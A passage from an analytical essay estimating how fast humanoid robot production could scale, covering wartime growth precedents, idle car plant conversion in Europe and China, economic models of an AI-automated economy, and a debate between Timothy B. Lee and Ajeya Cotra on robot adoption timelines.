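A refit saves so little because the building is the easier part. Denain and Rivière point out that a manufacturer also has to install and test precision equipment, develop the process and train the workers, whether the hall is old or new. The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi took three years to build its car factory, according to Hindustan Times' *China's Car Industry Is Wowing the World—but Crashing at Home*. The three years probably start from its decision to make cars, and so include much more than construction.

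### Ninefold growth every year

To show how fast output could grow once the first plants are running, the table uses six cases in which Denain and Rivière compare yearly growth before and after a demand shock. The first two columns of figures are theirs. The others show how long output would take at the faster rate to double, and to grow from the 16,000 humanoids of 2025 to a billion.

| Case | Growth a year before | Growth a year after | Doubling time after | Years from 16,000 to a billion |
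|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 8 months | 11 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 6 months | 7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 13 months | 17 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1× | 4.65× | 5 months | 7 |
| Drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 30 months | 40 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1× | 1.7× | 16 months | 21 |

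The drone row probably covers drones of all kinds, although Denain and Rivière label it as world production of FPV drones, the small ones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. They say that FPV output grew from craft-workshop scale to more than 2 million a year, which is much faster than the 1.32-fold growth in the row.

Raising annual output from 16,000 robots to a billion in five years would require a 62,500-fold increase, or about 9.1-fold growth every year. Output would have to reach 146,000 in 2026, 1.3 million in 2027, 12 million in 2028, 110 million in 2029 and a billion in 2030. The fastest case in the table reached 4.65-fold, about half the required rate, and that industry started from almost nothing.

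The industry is probably behind this path already. Bank of America projects 90,000 humanoids for 2026, 5.6 times the 2025 figure. Output would then have to grow tenfold in each of the following four years. Making 12 million robots in 2028 would take 72 million planetary reducers, 24 times today's output, but reducer makers currently plan only to double their output by then.

One can still argue for ninefold growth a year. Humanoid output has been doubling every six months, or growing fourfold a year, and the shocks in the most comparable cases multiplied the growth factor by up to 2.2. Multiplying the two gives 8.8-fold growth, roughly what Kokotajlo guessed for a world at war. But Denain and Rivière don't trust the fourfold rate. The two fastest-growing cases in the table also don't support multiplying an already high rate by 2.2. American tank output was growing 2.57-fold before the shock,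 and the shock multiplied that factor by only 1.7.

A more generous use of the table starts at the end of 2027, when Denain and Rivière expect output of about 200,000 robots a year. If output then grew as fast as synthetic rubber production did, it would pass a billion a year in the middle of 2033, and if it grew as fast as American fighter plane production, it would do so in 2036. In either case, wartime growth would have to continue for longer than the United States fought in the Second World War.

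### Idle car plants

Carmakers would convert their unused capacity first, because doing so would not reduce their car sales. BCG estimates, from S&P data, that the world's larger car plants ran at 54% of maximum capacity in 2025. It treats 80% as full use in practice, since plants need slack for maintenance, model changes and breakdowns. The table shows how many more cars a year each region could have made at 80% use, and how many robots that spare capacity could make instead, at 0.9 robots per car (the ratio based on floor space) and at 3 (the upper end of the ratio based on number of pieces).

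| Region | Cars made in 2025 | Share of maximum capacity | Surplus at 80% use | Robots a year at 0.9 per car | Robots a year at 3 per car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 14 million | 59% | 5 million | 4.5 million | 15 million |
| Americas | 18 million | 60% | 6 million | 5.4 million | 18 million |
| Asia | 54 million | 52% | 29 million | 26 million | 87 million |
| All three | 86 million | 54% | 40 million | 36 million | 120 million |

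BCG leaves out small plants and several countries, including Russia and Turkey, so its figure of 86 million is lower than the 93.1 million light vehicles that Automotive Logistics (2026) gives for 2025, also from S&P data.

Idle plants alone could therefore hold enough assembly lines for 36 to 120 million robots a year, several times the 5 to 10 million that Denain and Rivière call plausible for 2030. Reaching that output would require mature lines with all the parts they need. At the output per square metre that RoboFab probably achieves now, the same floor space would produce only 1 to 3 million robots a year.

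Europe and the Americas, where a refit saves time, have surplus capacity for 11 million cars a year, out of 40 million worldwide. That capacity could make 10 to 33 million robots a year, which roughly matches or exceeds the 5 to 15 million a year that reducer makers could supply parts for by 2030 after a demand shock.

The surplus capacity is unevenly spread. Within a single European carmaker, capacity use can range from 23% at one plant to more than 100% at another, according to BCG. The average European plant made 150,000 cars in 2025. At that size, the world surplus equals about 270 plants. If each refit cost USD 2 billion, as Ford's in Louisville does, the total would be about USD 530 billion, or 21 times Tesla's total planned investment for 2026. A robot line might cost less than Ford's truck line, but no company has published a figure.

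China has the most idle capacity. Its plants can make about 63 million light vehicles a year, more than three times what Chinese buyers are likely to purchase in 2026, according to Hindustan Times. IHS Markit's *Global Light Vehicle Production Summary* (2026) forecasts output of 32.6 million for Greater China that year, which is 52% of capacity. Running the plants at 80% of capacity would leave room for about 18 million more cars than forecast, equivalent to 16 to 53 million robots a year.

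Official figures suggest a smaller surplus. National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Industrial Capacity Utilization Rate in the Second Quarter of 2026* (2026) puts car manufacturing at 70.8% of capacity, which would mean a surplus of only about 6 million cars if the rate applied to the number of cars. But the bureau measures output and capacity by value, so expensive cars from busy plants count for more than cheap ones from quiet plants. S&P Global Mobility (2026) finds that established foreign carmakers used 46% of their capacity in Greater China between 2020 and 2025, and 68% in Europe. S&P bases capacity on normal working hours without overtime, which gives a higher percentage than BCG's maximum capacity would, so these companies' Chinese plants were probably used less than the average for Asia.

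Converting some Chinese plants would displace almost no car production. The electric-car maker Skyworth said in 2021 that its main plant could make 100,000 vehicles a year, but it sold only 660 in China in the first nine months of 2026. Volkswagen and its Chinese partners have closed three factories and cut their capacity from about 5 million cars a year to 4 million. If refitted, that lost capacity would produce 0.9 to 3 million robots a year, about the total output that Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable for 2030.

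The surplus could grow by several million cars' worth of capacity if other countries shut out Chinese cars. Chinese factories made 23.2 million vehicles in the first nine months of 2026, 4.5% fewer than a year earlier, according to SteelOrbis' *CAAM* (2026). Output fell so little only because exports rose. Business Today's *China's auto industry profit margin crashes from 9% to 3.6%* (2026) reports that domestic sales fell 22.3% in the first ten months while exports rose 74.6%, to about 7.9 million.

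Provincial officials slow the closures by supporting weak brands, because they win promotion by raising tax revenue and keeping people employed, according to Tu Le, a consultant quoted by Hindustan Times. A robot line would also provide jobs and taxes, so officials are less of an obstacle to conversion than to closure. He Xiaopeng, the head of XPeng, says cars alone are no longer a viable business. Chinese carmakers earned a profit margin of only 3.6% in the first eight months of 2026, so they would lose little profit by making fewer cars.

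### Why carmakers would keep most of their plants

If the remaining plants ran at 80%, about a third of the world's car capacity could switch to robots without reducing car output (1 − 54 ÷ 80 = 32%). In practice the share is smaller. BCG expects trade barriers and local rules to keep carmakers from using spare plants in one region to supply another, so production from a closed European plant can't easily move to a Chinese one.

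If more than a third of car capacity were converted, people would have to buy fewer cars, and prices would rise. Todd's answer to this objection was that converting half the plants would still yield half a billion robots a year. The other half of today's capacity, run at 80%, would produce about 63 million cars, 27% fewer than in 2025. How much prices would rise depends on how readily buyers forgo a car as prices go up. If a 1% rise in price cuts purchases by about 1%, a common rough assumption, the average price would go from USD 35,000 to about USD 48,000. Each car still made would then bring in USD 13,000 more than it does now.

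A plant owner would convert only if the robots made in place of one car earned at least that much profit:

- One robot sold at USD 100,000 would need a margin of 13%.
- One robot sold at USD 25,000 would need a margin of 52%.
- Three robots sold at USD 10,000 would need a margin of 43%.
- Nine robots sold at USD 2,000, as Todd's estimate implies, would need a margin of 72%.

Converting half the car plants would be profitable while robots are scarce and expensive, but would become unprofitable as robots get cheaper. Todd's estimate combines a very large share of converted plants with a very low robot price, and the two are unlikely to occur together in an ordinary market. Large margins on a USD 2,000 robot would attract new factories, and competition would then reduce the margins.

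This argument is weaker in a short emergency, because cars last a long time. The world has roughly 1.5 billion vehicles on the road. If carmakers made 23 million fewer a year for three years, the shortfall would be about 70 million, or 5% of the total, and most owners could keep an old car going. A government that gave robots the priority governments once gave tanks could convert far more than a third of the plants for a few years, if voters accepted higher car prices in the meantime.

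### What AI could speed up

Faster forecasts assume that AI can plan the work and that robots can later do it. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast an economy of AI and robots could grow. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work people do and can control robots, but that it invents no new technology.

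Binder's method uses input-output tables, which the US government compiles by asking firms what they buy from every other industry. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, records the electricity, ore and machining that go into the metal. Companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment. Binder uses the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, and treats the robots and chips that replace workers as one more product. He calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they produced.

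In a simplified example, buildings and machines worth USD 100 produce USD 70 of new buildings and machines a year, after subtracting materials and wear. If the new ones go straight to work, the stock doubles in about a year. Today's economy can't grow this fast because it would have no workers for the extra factories. Binder finds that an automated economy would double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. Robots and chips are such a small share of the total that even a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly change the result.

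The early years would be much slower. Today's economy mostly makes consumer goods and services, and has few autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make more. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity supply doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years. Humanoids would be only part of that number, because his robots also include factory arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and manipulators on wheels. Going from 30 million robots to a billion takes about five doublings. At one doubling a year, that would happen eight or nine years after AI can do all the work.

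Converting car assembly plants would do little to shorten this timeline, because they lack the machine tools that are scarce in Binder's model, though gearbox and engine plants have them. Binder also expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first as investors compete for machinery, which would lead idle factories to restart. Some of those would be car plants, which might go back to making cars. Robot makers would then have to compete with carmakers for the idle capacity in China and Europe.

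Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar doubling time by simpler routes. American factories produced about USD 2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with about USD 5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the paper has "billions", evidently a mistake). At that rate, factories that made only more factories would take about two years to double their total value. Davidson and Hadshar think good direction by AI could make this two to four times faster, and they settle on a doubling time of about a year.

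Their other method estimates how soon a humanoid would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about USD 40,000 a year. A robot working day and night at twice the average worker's pace would do six times as much work, worth USD 240,000 a year. If it cost USD 100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But owners would have to pay off their factories much faster, as Shulman also argued, and a robot industry that doubled in five months would need to build new factories within weeks instead of the usual one to two years. Allowing for this raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheaper AI labour lowers it to about one. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less than the first. Near the end of the same appendix, they put the initial doubling time at "a few years", so their "about a year" is best read as the fast end of their range.

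They also expect growth to accelerate, because robots become cheaper as factories make more of them. They estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. Suppose there are 10 million robots and the first doubling takes a year. Reaching a billion takes 6.6 doublings, or nearly seven years at a constant growth rate. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, it takes under five years, and if it doubles after every one, about two. They base this range on other industries, such as chemicals and energy, because no reliable data exist for robots.

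Both estimates apply to a period when machines can already do the work, so they are little guide to how fast human engineers could refit a plant in 2028. They also weaken the case for conversion in the longer run, because an industry that can double every year or two will soon have built more factories than carmakers have. Converted plants would matter most in the first few doublings.

### From a working prototype to a hundred million robots

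Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks even the first stage will take much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of the AI-testing organisation METR, he estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. He doesn't think such a prototype exists yet.

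His estimate implies that the number of robots would grow 1.5- to 2.4-fold every year to go from 16,000 to 100 million in 10 to 20 years, or 1.7- to 3-fold to reach a billion. Those rates are within the range that wars produced in the table of demand shocks, but they would have to continue for a decade or two.

Lee relies mainly on two companies he has followed. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship used small wheeled robots to deliver lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profits held it back, since the hardware needed no breakthrough. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but the company will still need years to replace most taxi drivers. Two cases chosen from memory are weak evidence about humanoid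 robots, which would be much more valuable. A lunch robot saves far less money than a robot that does a full-time factory job. But the two cases do show that a machine can work for years before buyers want millions of them.

Repair could hold back demand for humanoids in the same way. Lee gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because its elbow motor has worn out. Even if robots were much more reliable and each needed only two hours of a technician's time a month, a fleet of 100 million would occupy 1.2 million technicians full time. Robots could eventually do the repairs, but they would first have to be good at fine assembly.

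Lee also doubts that most employers want a humanoid. He argues that for most tasks a simpler robot bolted to the floor is cheaper, more durable and can do 90% of the job, with a person needed only to carry the box of parts to it. A factory that automates this way buys robot arms and keeps some workers. If he is right, better AI would first raise demand for arms and specialised machines, and many idle car plants would stay idle or make something else.

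Cotra thinks software holds humanoids back more than hardware does. Companies already make thousands of them, so better AI would have robots to control as soon as it arrived. She asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate once good robots existed and output was doubling every year. He agreed that manufacturing growth is predictable once it starts, but said the time needed to make a robot reliable enough to be worth buying is not. Output doubling every year from 16,000 robots would reach 100 million in about 13 years and a billion in 16, both within Lee's range. Cotra and Lee therefore disagree more about when this growth will start than about how fast factories can expand.

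Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. The 90,000 that Bank of America forecasts for 2026 would be such a rise. But most purchases are still for research and marketing, so repeat orders from warehouses and factories would be much better evidence against him.
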